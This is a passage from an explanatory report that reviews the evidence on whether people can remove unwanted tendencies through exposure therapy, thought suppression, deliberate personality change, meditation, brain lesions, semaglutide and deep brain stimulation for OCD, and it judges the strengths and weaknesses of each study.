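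These methods follow from the laboratory work, but their results with people have been disappointing. *Great expectations* (Kooistra, 2026) lists nine experiments since 2014 that tested them, mostly on volunteers with phobias or other raised anxiety, and concludes that none showed a greater reduction in symptoms. In one, with 50 young people who had specific phobias, approaching the feared thing in small steps violated expectations less than taking large steps but reduced symptoms more.

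Kooistra's conclusion is slightly harsh. In one of the nine experiments, people with spider phobia who practised with several spiders had less fear return at follow-up than people who practised with one, although practising in several places did not help. The dissertation *Examination of the Benefits of Inhibitory Retrieval Strategies and Associated Mechanisms* is also more favourable. It reports that occasionally letting the feared event happen reduced the return of fear a week later. Since these methods are mainly meant to prevent relapse, a test at the end of treatment may miss their benefit.

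Kooistra's own studies of post-traumatic stress disorder found no added benefit either. Some of the patients could name only feared outcomes that couldn't be tested, such as "going crazy" or harm that might take years to appear. Ordinary exposure also violates expectations to some extent, since Leila finds out with either method that the dog doesn't bite her. Bouton could therefore be right about what extinction leaves behind even if Craske's changes add little.

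### Can people banish a thought?

In exposure therapy, the patient deliberately provokes the reaction she wants to lose. The more obvious approach is to try not to have the thought at all.

In 1987 Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked students to spend five minutes saying aloud whatever came to mind while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. On average, they thought of it more than once a minute. The researchers then told the same students to think of the bear, and these students did so more often than students who had been thinking of it from the start. Psychologists call this increase a rebound. Wegner proposed that people can keep a thought away only by checking whether they are having it, and that this checking keeps the thought easy to bring to mind.

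Later meta-analyses supported the rebound effect but suggested it was less dramatic. Jonathan Abramowitz and colleagues found a small to moderate effect in 2001. In 2020, Deming Wang and colleagues found that rebound was fairly consistent, but that trying to suppress a thought made it more frequent during the attempt only when people were also doing another mentally demanding task. On average, then, people can suppress a thought for a few minutes if nothing else demands their attention.

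Suppressing a thought may be hard partly because the thought is forbidden. *Taming the white bear* reports that people found suppression easier when they were allowed to think the thought.

*Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (Mamat and Anderson, 2023) found that suppressing fearful thoughts can help people, although many therapists came to advise against it. In the study, 120 adults in 16 countries trained online for three days to suppress either fearful or neutral thoughts. The suppressed fears did not rebound, and people remembered them less well and found them less vivid and upsetting. After the training, participants reported less anxiety and depression, and the improvement in depression was still there three months later. People with high anxiety or symptoms of post-traumatic stress from the pandemic benefited most.

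The training used a version of the think/no-think method, which is quite different from Wegner's task. In Wegner's task, participants try not to think of a white bear for minutes at a time, with nothing to prompt the thought, and the researcher counts how often it returns. In think/no-think, participants see a reminder for a few seconds and attend to it while stopping the associated memory or image from coming to mind. They repeat this many times, and the researcher later tests how well they recall what they suppressed.

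The two results can both be correct, because a general ban on a thought forces people to keep looking for it, whereas think/no-think tells them exactly when to stop it and gives them practice. Other studies using the method have found similar results. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* describes one by Roland Benoit and colleagues, in which people who suppressed imagined future disasters remembered them less well and felt less anxious about them afterwards.

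It is less clear why the training improved people's mood. Someone who repeatedly looks at a reminder of her fear while nothing bad happens is also getting a mild form of exposure, which could explain some of the benefit. People may also have kept suppressing after the study ended. According to *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, more than 80 per cent of participants reported using the technique long-term in their own lives. If the lasting benefit depends on continued suppression, it is override, although the weaker memories suggest that the training also changed some of what people had stored.

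The study also doesn't show that patients with OCD should fight their intrusive thoughts. The participants were not OCD patients, and stopping a thought for a few seconds, as they practised, is very different from the distraction and checking that often keep OCD going. For example, someone who checks the cot whenever she pictures an injury to her baby never finds out that the baby would have been safe without the check.

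### What patients are left with

For fears and compulsions, successful therapy most often overrides the tendency without removing it. Leila could walk past dogs every day without effort, because the newer memory comes to mind first, but she would still have the tendency. A long gap, an unfamiliar place or a bad shock could bring the fear back.

Exposure also replaces avoidance, which is how most people manage a phobia before they seek help. This is a gain even when the fear only halves. Leila may then be able to visit a friend who owns a dog, and each visit strengthens the second memory.

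Depression fits the scheme less well, because an episode may have no particular cue. A patient might learn in therapy to notice a gloomy thought and question it, which is a form of override if the thought keeps coming. If she becomes depressed again three years later, researchers usually can't tell whether an old tendency has returned or new troubles have caused a new episode. Patients who still have gloomy thoughts but stop fighting them have reached acceptance, which is the goal of some therapies.

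Many patients never relapse, and therapy may have erased the fear in some of them. We can't tell from their records, because a patient whose fear is gone shows the same lack of symptoms as one who hasn't encountered the conditions that would bring it back. Exposure therapists have mostly stopped aiming for erasure, though a few researchers still pursue it with drugs that may disrupt the stored memory.

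## Can people change their character through resolve or meditation?

Most people who wish they were different have no disorder for a therapist to treat. They think they worry too much, talk too little or never finish anything, and they hope to change through resolve or a practice such as meditation. After a few months of trying, they usually say they have changed somewhat. Their friends notice less change, and in one large recent trial, people on the waiting list for training changed about as much as those who received it.

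### Who wants to change, and what

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad dispositions, known as the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience and emotional stability. An extraverted person, for example, tends to be talkative and lively in many settings, not only at parties. The opposite of emotional stability is neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious, gloomy or irritable.

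*You Have to Follow Through* (Hudson, Briley and colleagues, 2018) cites surveys in which 85 to 95 per cent of people said they wanted to move towards the more socially desirable end of each trait. When researchers instead asked people whether they would like to change anything about their personality, about two thirds named something. *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (Gander and Wagner, 2023) reports that people typically want to change the traits that they and others think they lack.

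Many of these people want to change without rejecting anything in themselves. Suppose Omar would like to be more outgoing but sees nothing wrong with being quiet, while Ines thinks her constant worrying harms her and wants it to stop. Both would say on a survey that they want to change, but only Ines rejects one of her dispositions. Most of this research is about people who want more of a good trait, and the desire for more emotional stability is the closest it comes to a desire to be rid of something.

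### Wanting, accepting a task and doing it

*Volitional personality trait change* (Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley, 2015) reports two 16-week randomised experiments testing whether people can change their personality just because they want to. People who said at the start that they wanted more of a trait tended to rate themselves higher on it over time, and to report more of the everyday behaviour that goes with it.

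Hudson and Fraley also tested two ways of helping people change. One made no difference. In the other, people learned to write if-then plans for the changes they wanted, and they changed more than the control group. Hudson and colleagues later wrote more cautiously that this intervention worked in one study and did not replicate in the other.

Wanting to change seems to do very little on its own. Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024) estimated its effect from a pooled analysis of Hudson's studies, in the supplement to *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research*. Without any intervention, someone whose wish to change is one standard deviation stronger than average shifts by about 0.14 standard deviations in three months, averaged across the five traits. The numbers behind this estimate imply that someone with an average wish would shift by about 0.08 over the same period,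 so the stronger wish adds about 0.06. For two of the five traits, a stronger wish went with slightly less change.

Even this small effect may depend on contact with researchers. Erica Baranski and colleagues asked about 500 adults and 360 students what they wanted to change about themselves, then deliberately left them alone until asking again, after a year for the adults and six months for the students. Neuroscience News' *Want to change your personality?* reports that neither group had moved towards its goals. The students who most wanted to be conscientious had become less so. Where people's wishes did predict some change, people thought they had changed more than their scores showed.

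Hudson's participants, by contrast, rated their own personality every week for four months. Baranski thinks that regular contact helps people change, which is plausible, since each questionnaire reminds them of their goal. But a student who has told a researcher that she wants to be more outgoing may also start to rate herself a little more generously.

In a 2018 study, Hudson and colleagues distinguished wanting to change from working at it. At the start of a 15-week semester, 377 psychology students chose which traits to work on. Sixty per cent chose emotional stability and 53 per cent chose extraversion. Each week they accepted one to four small tasks from a list, and a week later reported how often they had done them. A student working on extraversion might start by saying hello to a stranger, then introduce herself to one, and then ask someone new two questions.

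Completing tasks made a difference, but choosing a trait to change did not once the researchers allowed for the number of tasks a student completed. A student who completed two extraversion tasks a week could expect to gain about 0.17 standard deviations in extraversion over the semester, while one who completed none could expect to lose 0.04 a month. The pattern was similar for conscientiousness and emotional stability, unclear for agreeableness and reversed for openness. Hard tasks worked no better overall than easy ones such as tidying the icons on a phone.

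Among students who had completed the same number of tasks, those who had accepted more tasks tended to move away from their goal. Failing at a task may have discouraged them, or they may have been having a bad semester anyway. The main result has the same weakness, because nobody assigned students at random to complete their tasks, and someone whose shyness is already fading will find it easier to talk to strangers. Only 115 of the 377 students supplied data in the final week.

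The tasks for emotional stability show why it is harder to remove an unwanted tendency than to develop a missing one. The researchers could not ask people to "stop feeling angry", because nobody can carry that out as a task. Instead, they asked people to exercise, spend time with friends, keep a journal or meditate, and hoped this would reduce negative feelings. New Year's resolutions to stop something may have the same problem.

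Hudson and colleagues expect repeated behaviour to become a trait because it becomes automatic, as habits do. In this report's terms, a shy man who makes himself greet people first overrides his shyness and later acquires a new disposition to greet them. That may be right, but a trait score only sums up how someone usually thinks, feels and acts. His score would rise even if every greeting still took effort, and it can't show whether his reluctance would return if he stopped practising.

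### Do friends notice?

Ines could rate herself as calmer without worrying any less. She may have spent three months reading about anxiety and decided that hers is mild by comparison, or she may not want to believe that her work was wasted. Researchers therefore need evidence that doesn't come from her.

Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, asked friends, relatives and partners as well. They recruited 1,523 people to use a phone app for three months. Each person chose a trait to increase or decrease, and a chatbot sent daily information, exercises and encouragement. The table gives the changes as effect sizes:

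| Goal | Rated by the person | Rated by observers |
|---|---|---|
| More of a trait | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Less of a trait | −0.58 | −0.22 (not significant) |

These changes were still present three months after people stopped using the app. The result for people who wanted more of a trait is some of the best evidence that people can deliberately change more than their questionnaire answers. But the people trying to reduce a trait are the most relevant to this report, and although they reported the largest change, their friends did not reliably see it.

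Worry is harder to see from outside than sociability, so observers may have missed a real improvement. The estimate of −0.22 is also in the direction of improvement, and too uncertain to rule out a change. But participants picked their own observers, some of whom may have known what the participant was trying to change and looked for it. That would make the observers' ratings too favourable.

The trial has two other weaknesses. The control group waited only one month before getting the app, so nobody knows how much untreated people would have changed over the full three months or by the follow-up. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) also reports that only 552 of the 1,523 participants filled in the questionnaire at the end, and those who stayed were probably the ones who felt the app was helping them.

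Olaru and colleagues also examined which parts of each trait had changed. People who wanted to be more extraverted reported becoming much more sociable, but not more assertive or energetic. Those who wanted to be more conscientious became moderately more productive and organised, but not more responsible. People seem to be doing more of a few particular things, which is worthwhile but much narrower than a change of character. In the three largest groups, including the 168 people who wanted less negative emotion, observers reported small changes that were not statistically significant.

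Haehner and colleagues pooled seven intervention studies and found a small average change of 0.22 standard deviations from before to after, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero (0.005) to 0.43. The effects for extraversion (0.38) and conscientiousness (0.31) were statistically clear. Neuroticism changed by about as much (0.33), but its interval ran from −0.17 to 0.83, so the data are compatible with no change.

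The pooled change at follow-up was larger, 0.37, mostly because the studies that included a follow-up had already found bigger changes at the end of the intervention (0.31), rather than because people kept improving on their own. Still, the effects did not fade the way those of the five-minute exercises against implicit bias did.

### What the people on the waiting list reported

The pooled figures compare people with their earlier selves, so they include any change that would have happened anyway. *What explains personality change intervention effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025) tested how large that change might be. In three studies with a total of 2,094 people, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two three-month online programmes, one that trained people to improve themselves and one that trained them to accept themselves as they were. The second study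 added a waiting list, and the researchers checked everyone again six months after the start.

People in both programmes ended up closer to their ideal personality and felt better about their lives, but people on the waiting list changed by a similar amount. The differences between the trained groups and the waiting list were not statistically significant, so the study did not show that either programme caused the improvement.

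The third study compared different kinds of control group, and suggests that the way researchers recruit may be responsible. An advertisement for a study on changing your personality attracts people who are ready to change, and leads them to expect it. Krämer and colleagues think this may have produced the improvements in neuroticism, conscientiousness and extraversion. Some of those people may have started to change when they signed up, so their improvement may be real even though it can't be credited to the training.

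People's ideals stayed the same in both groups, which is another odd result for the self-acceptance programme. A person can close the gap between what she is and what she wants to be by changing herself or by lowering her ideals. Acceptance training should work in the second way, as it did for Dev, who stopped holding his smoking against himself. Those who had trained in acceptance also reported that their personality had improved, which is hard to explain unless much of the change was in how they saw themselves.

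In the app trial, unlike this one, people using the app reported more change than people waiting for it. The app gave them daily contact with a coach, which may be a stronger treatment, and the app trial also had a shorter waiting period. The 2025 result is more troubling for the field because it shows that nearly all of the apparent success can also occur in a control group.

In *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025) used eight weekly group sessions to teach 165 adults aged 19 to 78 how to handle stress and get on with people. Participants filled in questionnaires and also took a version of the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which is harder to fake. It measures how readily people associate themselves with words such as "calm" or "talkative".

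Self-ratings of emotional stability on the questionnaire rose by about two thirds of a standard deviation during the course and were still at that level a year later. The IAT scores for emotional stability, which measure how quickly people link "me" with "calm", did not reliably change. For extraversion, self-ratings rose a little and then partly slipped back over the following year, while the IAT scores rose and stayed up.

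This is weak evidence either way, because IAT scores vary so much from one session to the next. A research group's post about the trial, also called *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, mentions another recent study that did find a change in implicit emotional stability. The trial had a waiting list, but Küchler and colleagues did not use it in this analysis, and only 100 people answered after a year. The participants were also unusually keen, since they paid a fee to take part and most eligible people never enrolled.

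Together, these studies make it likely that people who practise a new behaviour for months come to do it more, and that others can sometimes tell. The evidence that people lose a tendency they dislike is much weaker and consists mostly of self-reports.

### Personality change during therapy

The largest body of evidence on reducing neuroticism comes from therapy studies that also measured personality. The patients sought treatment for depression, anxiety or addiction rather than to change their personality. Brent Roberts and colleagues pooled 207 such studies in *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention*, published in 2017. Trait scores changed by 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks. The results were similar in experimental and non-experimental studies.

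Olaru and colleagues' summary of the review notes that the largest change was a fall in neuroticism, followed by a rise in extraversion. Most of the change came in the first few weeks, and it levelled off after eight to ten weeks. In a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2017), Roberts said that patients gained about half as much emotional stability in three months as people usually gain over their adult lives.

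Such rapid change is suspect because it may only reflect recovery from illness. Someone going through a depressive episode will agree that she worries a lot and rarely feels relaxed. When the episode lifts she will disagree, and her neuroticism score will fall, though she may only have returned to her earlier personality. Roberts replies that therapy did more than lift patients' mood, because about 50 of the studies followed them well beyond the end of therapy and found that they had kept the gains.

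The follow-ups rule out a good mood that wears off in a week, but not recovery from an illness, because a patient who recovers and stays well will also keep her lower score. To distinguish recovery from a change in character, researchers would need to know what she was like before she fell ill. If she is now calmer than she was then, therapy has changed her character as well as ending the episode. Few patients fill in a personality questionnaire in the year before they become depressed, so this evidence is rare.

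### What Buddhist practice is meant to end

Buddhist traditions go much further than therapists in claiming that a person can permanently end craving, anger and the sense of being a separate self. Early Buddhist texts in Pali say that such a person has cut off the defilements at the root, like a palm tree reduced to a stump, so that they cannot grow again. The texts distinguish erasing a disposition in this way from behaving well. In one discourse, the Buddha points out that a newborn baby has no idea of a self but already has the underlying tendency to believe in one.

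The change is supposed to come in stages. The Anapanasati Sutta, a discourse on mindfulness of breathing, describes four kinds of advanced practitioner by what each has left behind:

| Stage | What the person has left behind |
|---|---|
| Stream-enterer | The belief in a lasting self, doubt about the path, and faith in rules and rituals for their own sake |
| Once-returner | The same, with greed, hatred and delusion also weaker |
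| Non-returner | Sensual desire and ill will as well |
| Arahant | Everything that remains, including the craving to exist and the feeling "I am" |

A person loses the belief in a self first and the feeling of being one last, so in between they can be certain that there is no self and still get angry. Tibetan Buddhism uses a different, longer scheme, but it also holds that understanding a teaching only begins to change a person. Change comes through following ethical rules, studying and, above all, meditating, often over decades or, in the traditional view, many lifetimes.

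### Meditation against a fair comparison

Nearly all controlled trials of meditation test something far more modest, usually a course of about eight weeks. In mindfulness meditation, the most common kind, people practise noticing their breath, sensations and thoughts without reacting to them. A pleasant weekly class might help people even without meditation, so the fairest trials use an "active control", which means the control group does something equally engaging, such as health education, exercise or relaxation.

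In 2014 Madhav Goyal and colleagues pooled 47 trials that had active controls and a total of 3,515 participants, most of whom had a medical or psychiatric problem. Mindfulness programmes reduced anxiety by 0.38 standard deviations and depression by 0.30 after about eight weeks. Three to six months later, the effects had shrunk to 0.22 and 0.23. The researchers found no evidence that meditation worked better than drugs, exercise or other behavioural therapies.

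A larger 2022 review by Simon Goldberg and colleagues covered 44 meta-analyses with more than 30,000 participants. People who took mindfulness courses usually improved more than people on a waiting list. When the comparison group received another treatment or activity, the effects tended to be smaller and were less often statistically significant, much as in psychotherapy research.

Feeling less anxious is different from becoming less angry or prejudiced. A 2018 meta-analysis by Ute Kreplin and colleagues looked at these changes more directly, using 22 randomised trials with healthy adults. Meditation seemed to increase compassion and empathy, but it had no clear effect on aggression or prejudice. Compassion increased only when the control group was a waiting list, and only when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study. Teachers who do research may teach better than others,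 but more probably their students knew what answers they hoped for.

Two often-cited experiments found an effect on implicit bias. In one, Adam Lueke and Bryan Gibson reported in 2015 that White students who listened to a ten-minute mindfulness recording showed less bias on the Implicit Association Test than students who listened to a different recording. But the students took the test immediately afterwards, and the effects of other short exercises disappeared within days.

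Yoona Kang and colleagues ran a better test in 2014. They assigned 101 adults to six weeks of loving-kindness meditation, in which people practise wishing others well, six weeks of discussing loving-kindness without meditating, or a waiting list. Implicit bias against Black people and homeless people fell among those who meditated but not among those who only talked. Because both groups heard the same ideas, this is more convincing than a comparison with a waiting list alone. But each group had only about 34 people, and the habit-breaking training looked just as promising at first, so it would be unwise to rely on the result without a large replication and a long follow-up.

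A Buddhist teacher could fairly object that none of these trials tests the traditional claim, which is about decades of practice rather than eight weeks. But researchers can't randomly assign people to practise for decades, so they have to study people who chose to. People who stay in a monastery for forty years may have been calm to begin with, and those whom the practice did not help may have left.

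### A monk and a loud noise

In 2012 the psychologists Robert Levenson and Paul Ekman and the Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard published a case study of a monk who had meditated for about 40 years. They tested whether he could reduce his startle reflex, the blink, grimace and jolt that follow a sudden loud noise. The reflex is a good test because it is very fast and people can't easily suppress it.

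The noise was a burst of 115 decibels, about as loud as a chainsaw, lasting a tenth of a second. The monk heard it 24 times, six times in each of four conditions. In one, he practised open presence, a meditation in which he stayed aware of everything without fixing on anything. In another, he concentrated on a single object. In a third, he distracted himself with other thoughts, to test whether mere distraction would make a difference. In the fourth, the noise came without any warning or instructions. The researchers recorded his face and bodily responses such as heart rate, and varied the order of the conditions so that getting used to the noise would not favour any of them.

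Both kinds of meditation reduced his reaction compared with distraction, and open presence reduced it more than concentration did. He therefore had considerable control over a primitive defensive response. But when he did not expect the noise, most aspects of his reaction were no different from those of 12 other men about his age.

The monk still had the reflex after 40 years of practice. He could turn it down while he was meditating, which is an unusually skilful form of override. As with the students who thought "good" when they saw a Black face, the effect depended on what he was doing at the time. Unlike the students, though, he may be able to keep it up for much of the day. An experienced meditator might be in something like open presence while he walks, eats and answers letters, which would make the override nearly permanent in practice.

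The experiment provides little evidence about the dispositions Buddhists most want to end, such as anger and craving. Buddhists don't claim that an awakened person stops blinking at loud noises, and the monk had no reason to reject his startle reflex. Anger and craving depend far more on how a person interprets events than the reflex does, so training might change them more deeply. The experiment also studied only one monk, who knew when he was meditating, and the comparison group did not try to meditate. Someone with a week's training might have managed part of the same effect.

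### Monastics and the fear of death

Attachment to self is much more central to Buddhist practice. Buddhist teachers say that if no lasting self exists, there is nobody for death to destroy, so a person who fully accepts this should have less to fear. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought personal identity matters less than people suppose, wrote that he found this view liberating and that it made him care less about his own death.

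Shaun Nichols and colleagues tested the idea in *Death and the Self* (2018). They questioned monastic Tibetan Buddhists, lay Tibetans, lay Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus in India and people in the United States. The researchers asked whether participants thought they would remain the same self over time, how much they feared death, and whether they would give up some extra life so that a stranger could live longer.

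The monastics denied the continuity of the self more strongly than any other group, as one would expect from their training. But they also reported significantly more fear of death than every other group, and they were the least willing to give up extra life for someone else. Nichols and colleagues had predicted that they would fear death less and be more generous.

This doesn't show that denying the self makes people afraid. The groups also differed in religion, language, income and way of life. People troubled by death may be drawn to a monastery, or stay in one. Tibetan monastics also spend a lot of time contemplating death, and their tradition warns of a bad rebirth for those who die unprepared, so the fear may come from other parts of the same teaching. The monastics may also have been franker than the Americans, some of whom perhaps prefer not to think about death, and a questionnaire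 can't distinguish a strong fear from a willingness to admit to one.

The study also doesn't show that meditation fails, since the researchers did not choose the monastics for their skill at it. Many Tibetan monastics spend most of their time on study, debate and ritual. A fairer test of the traditional claim would compare monastics of the same age and monastery who have spent very different amounts of time in retreat. It would ask them how they feel and also observe how they behave when a doctor gives them bad news.

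The study does count against the hope that adopting a belief will remove a fear the belief should make unreasonable. The monastics had spent years studying some of the best arguments against the self and evidently agreed with them, but were still afraid. Similarly, Gendler's visitors on the glass walkway trust the glass but still cling to the side. Early Buddhists knew about the problem. In one Pali discourse, a senior monk named Khemaka explains that he no longer regards anything in his body or mind as a self, but that the feeling "I am" still lingers, like the smell of soap in a freshly washed cloth.

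## What happens when the brain is changed directly?

A stroke, a drug or an electrode can change the brain without any effort from the person, whereas resolve, therapy and meditation change it only through what she does, thinks or feels. These direct changes are the nearest people have come to altering a disposition at its physical basis. Brain damage has ended some people's addictions within a day, but nobody can target such damage safely. Drugs and electrodes often weaken a tendency, but there is little evidence that the effect lasts after treatment stops. A single dose of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, may be an exception.

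### Smokers who lost the urge after a brain injury

In 2007 Nasir Naqvi and colleagues published a study of 69 smokers with brain damage. According to the review *The Insula*, those with damage to the insula, a fold deep inside the cortex, were more likely than the others to lose their addiction, quitting immediately and easily, without relapsing or feeling any urge to smoke afterwards.

In *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit*, Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues (2022) reanalysed scans of 67 patients from that research and added 62 patients from a second hospital. All 129 smoked daily when a stroke or other injury damaged part of their brain. Patients counted as having lost the addiction if they quit within a day of the injury, rated the difficulty of quitting at 1 or 2 out of 7, had not smoked since, and had felt no urge to. Thirty-four patients (26 per cent)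 met all four conditions, and 69 (53 per cent) kept smoking. The other 26 quit but did not meet every condition, for example because they still craved cigarettes.

Meeting this standard is close to having the addiction erased. The patients had smoked about 23 cigarettes a day on average, and the 34 who lost the addiction had smoked as much as those who never quit.

The evidence is observational, because researchers can't randomly assign people to have strokes. Patients could have quit because the stroke frightened them, because they had no cigarettes in the hospital, or because a doctor told them to stop. These reasons are less likely to explain why patients would never want a cigarette again. But the patients reported their urges from memory, and the researchers did not know how often they came across cigarettes after going home. Some may rarely have encountered their old smoking cues.

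All the patients had a fright and a hospital stay, so comparing those with injuries in different places helps separate the effect of the brain damage from the effect of those experiences. But Joutsa and colleagues did not find a place where damage reliably ended the addiction. Many of the injuries that ended it did not include the insula, though some did.

The researchers then used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which other regions' activity is correlated with activity in each damaged area. The injuries that ended addiction were in different places, but those places had similar connections. Their activity tends to rise and fall with activity in the insula and parts of the frontal lobes, and to fall when activity in another frontal area rises. The pattern was similar when the researchers analysed patients from the two hospitals separately (the maps had a correlation of 0.58),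 which makes it more likely that the damage itself ended the addiction in at least some patients.

Studies that follow patients from the time of their stroke depend less on what patients remember. *The insula in nicotine use disorder* describes one such study of 156 smokers. Those with insula damage were more likely to stay off cigarettes for three months and had fewer cravings and withdrawal symptoms.

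What else these patients lost is less clear. Among the 57 who took psychological tests, Joutsa and colleagues found no significant differences in intelligence, memory or mood between those who lost the addiction and those who kept smoking. But both groups had brain damage, so the comparison cannot reveal shared harm. Some single cases suggest a broader loss. *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage* lists a patient who had used alcohol, cocaine, opiates and other drugs for more than ten years. After a methadone overdose damaged a brain structure called the globus pallidus, the patient no longer got any pleasure from drugs.

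Surgeons have also destroyed small areas of brain tissue on purpose to treat addiction, but they have not agreed on which area to destroy.

### Drugs that reduce appetite

Semaglutide is a weekly injection for diabetes and obesity that imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after meals. Some patients taking such drugs noticed they had also lost interest in alcohol, so researchers began testing the drugs on drinkers.

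Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, randomly assigned 48 people to nine weeks of low-dose semaglutide or a placebo. Before treatment and near its end, participants could earn money in a laboratory by delaying their favourite drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Among the 25 who provided full data, those on semaglutide drank less, with a medium to large effect. In daily life they reported less craving and fewer drinks on the days they drank, but they did not drink on fewer days.

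Most of the people described so far struggled to lose a tendency they wanted to lose. The trial excluded anyone who was trying to cut down, yet its drinkers still partly lost their craving. The drug's effect therefore does not seem to depend on the person rejecting the habit.

A larger trial tested people who did want help. In *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026) gave 108 people with alcohol use disorder and obesity either semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks. Both groups also received cognitive behaviour therapy. MIMS's *Semaglutide may be beneficial to individuals with alcohol use disorder, obesity* reports that the share of days on which people drank heavily fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with the placebo. The placebo group therefore improved nearly two thirds as much as the semaglutide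 group.

The researchers collected no data on drinking after the trial ended, according to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet. Singh and Das (2026) review the trials in *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* and conclude that none has shown lasting abstinence or any benefit that continues after people stop taking the drug. They expect weight to return when treatment stops, and want researchers to check whether drinking also returns, which is still unknown.

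We also don't know what the drug changes. GLP-1 acts on brain regions involved in reward, so semaglutide may make alcohol less attractive. But it also makes people feel full and sometimes sick, and someone who drinks less because she feels sick hasn't lost her taste for alcohol. The fall in craving suggests that nausea is not the whole explanation. But Singh and Das describe a 2026 trial in which semaglutide tablets reduced craving in daily life but not in response to alcohol cues in a laboratory. This is discouraging, because the response to a cue is the part most like a standing disposition.

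The drug affects more than drinking. In Hendershot's trial, people taking it lost about 5 per cent of their body weight in ten weeks, and the few who smoked cut down more than smokers on the placebo. Someone who is overweight and smokes would welcome these side effects, but a thin drinker might not want to lose her appetite for food as well.

### Electrodes for obsessive-compulsive disorder

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a battery-powered device that sends a steady current through them. Doctors offer it to a small number of people with OCD whose symptoms are severe and have not improved with drugs or therapy. Doctors can adjust the current or turn it off, whereas the older operations destroy some brain tissue.

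Dufault, Potvin and Patry (2026), in *Effectiveness of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant OCD*, combined the results of 40 studies:

| | Randomised trials | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| Studies (patients) | 8 (83) | 32 (321) |
| Comparison | Current on or off | Before and after surgery |
| Fall in symptoms, on a scale from 0 to 40 | 6.9 points | 14.5 points |

In the studies without random assignment, 60 per cent of patients responded, meaning that their symptoms fell by at least 35 per cent, and 36 per cent reached remission. These are high rates for people whom other treatments had failed, but the randomised trials found less than half as much improvement. Part of the 14.5-point improvement in the studies without random assignment probably came from hope, therapy given alongside the stimulation, and the natural ups and downs of the illness. The randomised trials may also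 underestimate the effect of the stimulation, because they were short and doctors need months to find the best settings.

The improvement can last for many years while the current stays on. Cid-Rodríguez, Schmahl and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term outcomes of nucleus accumbens/anterior limb of the internal capsule*, followed 30 patients for 3 to 21 years. Their average score fell from 30 before surgery to 20 after a year and 14 at the last check, when 22 of them met the standard for response. Of the 15 who had responded within a year, 14 were still responding. One patient's score had fallen from 28 to 0. The study had no control group and left out four patients who had continued treatment elsewhere, so the true response rate may be lower.

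A brain stimulator's battery running out is a crude test of whether the tendency is still there. *Integrating precision medicine in the study and clinical treatment* describes a man who improved so much that he started dating and later married. He once went away for a long weekend without his charger, and the battery died. Within about 24 hours, all his symptoms had returned at full strength, including severe depression and thoughts of suicide.

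*Sustained Recovery in a Treatment-Refractory Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder Patient After Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a patient who, by contrast, stayed well without stimulation. At a routine check nine months after surgery, a psychiatrist found that the patient's battery had died long before without his noticing. His score was still 3, down from 22 before stimulation. A few months of current may have changed his brain permanently, or stopping the rituals may have let him learn that nothing bad happened without them, as in exposure therapy. He may also have recovered for some other reason. We can't tell from two cases which outcome is more common, but the man without his charger shows that years of good health don't prove the disorder has gone.

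### More themselves, or just different?

Stimulation often changes more than the symptoms. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 OCD patients after surgery and asked whether they had changed as people. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt they had not changed, and one felt less herself. Feeling more themselves makes sense if those patients had seen their compulsions as alien. One woman said her compulsions used to be in charge, with her somewhere behind them. She still had them after the operation, but said she was now in front.

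Other changes had no obvious connection with OCD. A man the researchers call Adrian, who estimated that he had lost 95 per cent of his compulsions, also switched from listening to the Rolling Stones to listening to Johnny Cash. Within minutes of the current being turned on, someone remarked that he had changed completely, and he agreed. The researchers' earlier paper on the interviews, *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, reports that patients became more confident and trusting, but also more impulsive and careless.

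*Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that calling such effects personality changes is misleading, because the treatment lets a person's own self develop once the illness no longer dominates it. That fits what most patients say, but it is hard to check because OCD often starts in childhood. Adrian, who had lived with OCD for 45 or 50 years, said he would have been a totally different person without it.

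Another difficulty in relying on what patients say is that the current may alter the judgement they use to assess its effects. De Haan and colleagues cite a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease whose relatives found them more impulsive after stimulation, although the patients reported no such change. One OCD patient quoted in *The phenomenology of deep brain stimulation-induced changes in OCD* felt happier and also "somewhat more indifferent" when the current came on. Someone who cares less about everything may stop minding a compulsion without losing it, which would be acceptance rather than removal. The fall in symptom scores suggests that stimulation does more than make patients indifferent, but a patient's approval after the operation is still weaker evidence than it seems. Relatives' accounts can help to check it, as can the patient's own view once the current has been off for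 a while.

### Can a drug erase a fear memory?

Some researchers have tried to change the original fear memory, whereas exposure therapy adds a competing one. When a person recalls a memory, it may become unstable for a few hours before the brain stores it again, in a process called reconsolidation. *From neuroscience to evidence based psychological treatments* explains that a drug which interferes with this process might weaken the fear. The usual candidate is propranolol, a common heart medicine that blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline.

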